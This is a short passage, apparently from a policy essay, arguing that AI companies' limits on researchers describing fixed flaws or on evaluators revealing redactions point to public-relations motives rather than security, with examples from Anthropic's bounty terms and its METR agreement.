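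The strongest evidence of a public-relations motive is a restriction that security cannot justify. A company has good reason to keep its weights on its own servers, hide an unfixed jailbreak, and vet people who receive a helpful-only model. It has much less reason to forbid researchers from describing a flaw in general terms long after every affected company has fixed it. Security also doesn't require an evaluator to conceal that the company redacted a report. Anthropic's terms for its weapons bounty allow it to forbid such descriptions even after a fix, while its agreement with METR bars it from making METR conceal redactions, so a company's openness can vary between its programmes.
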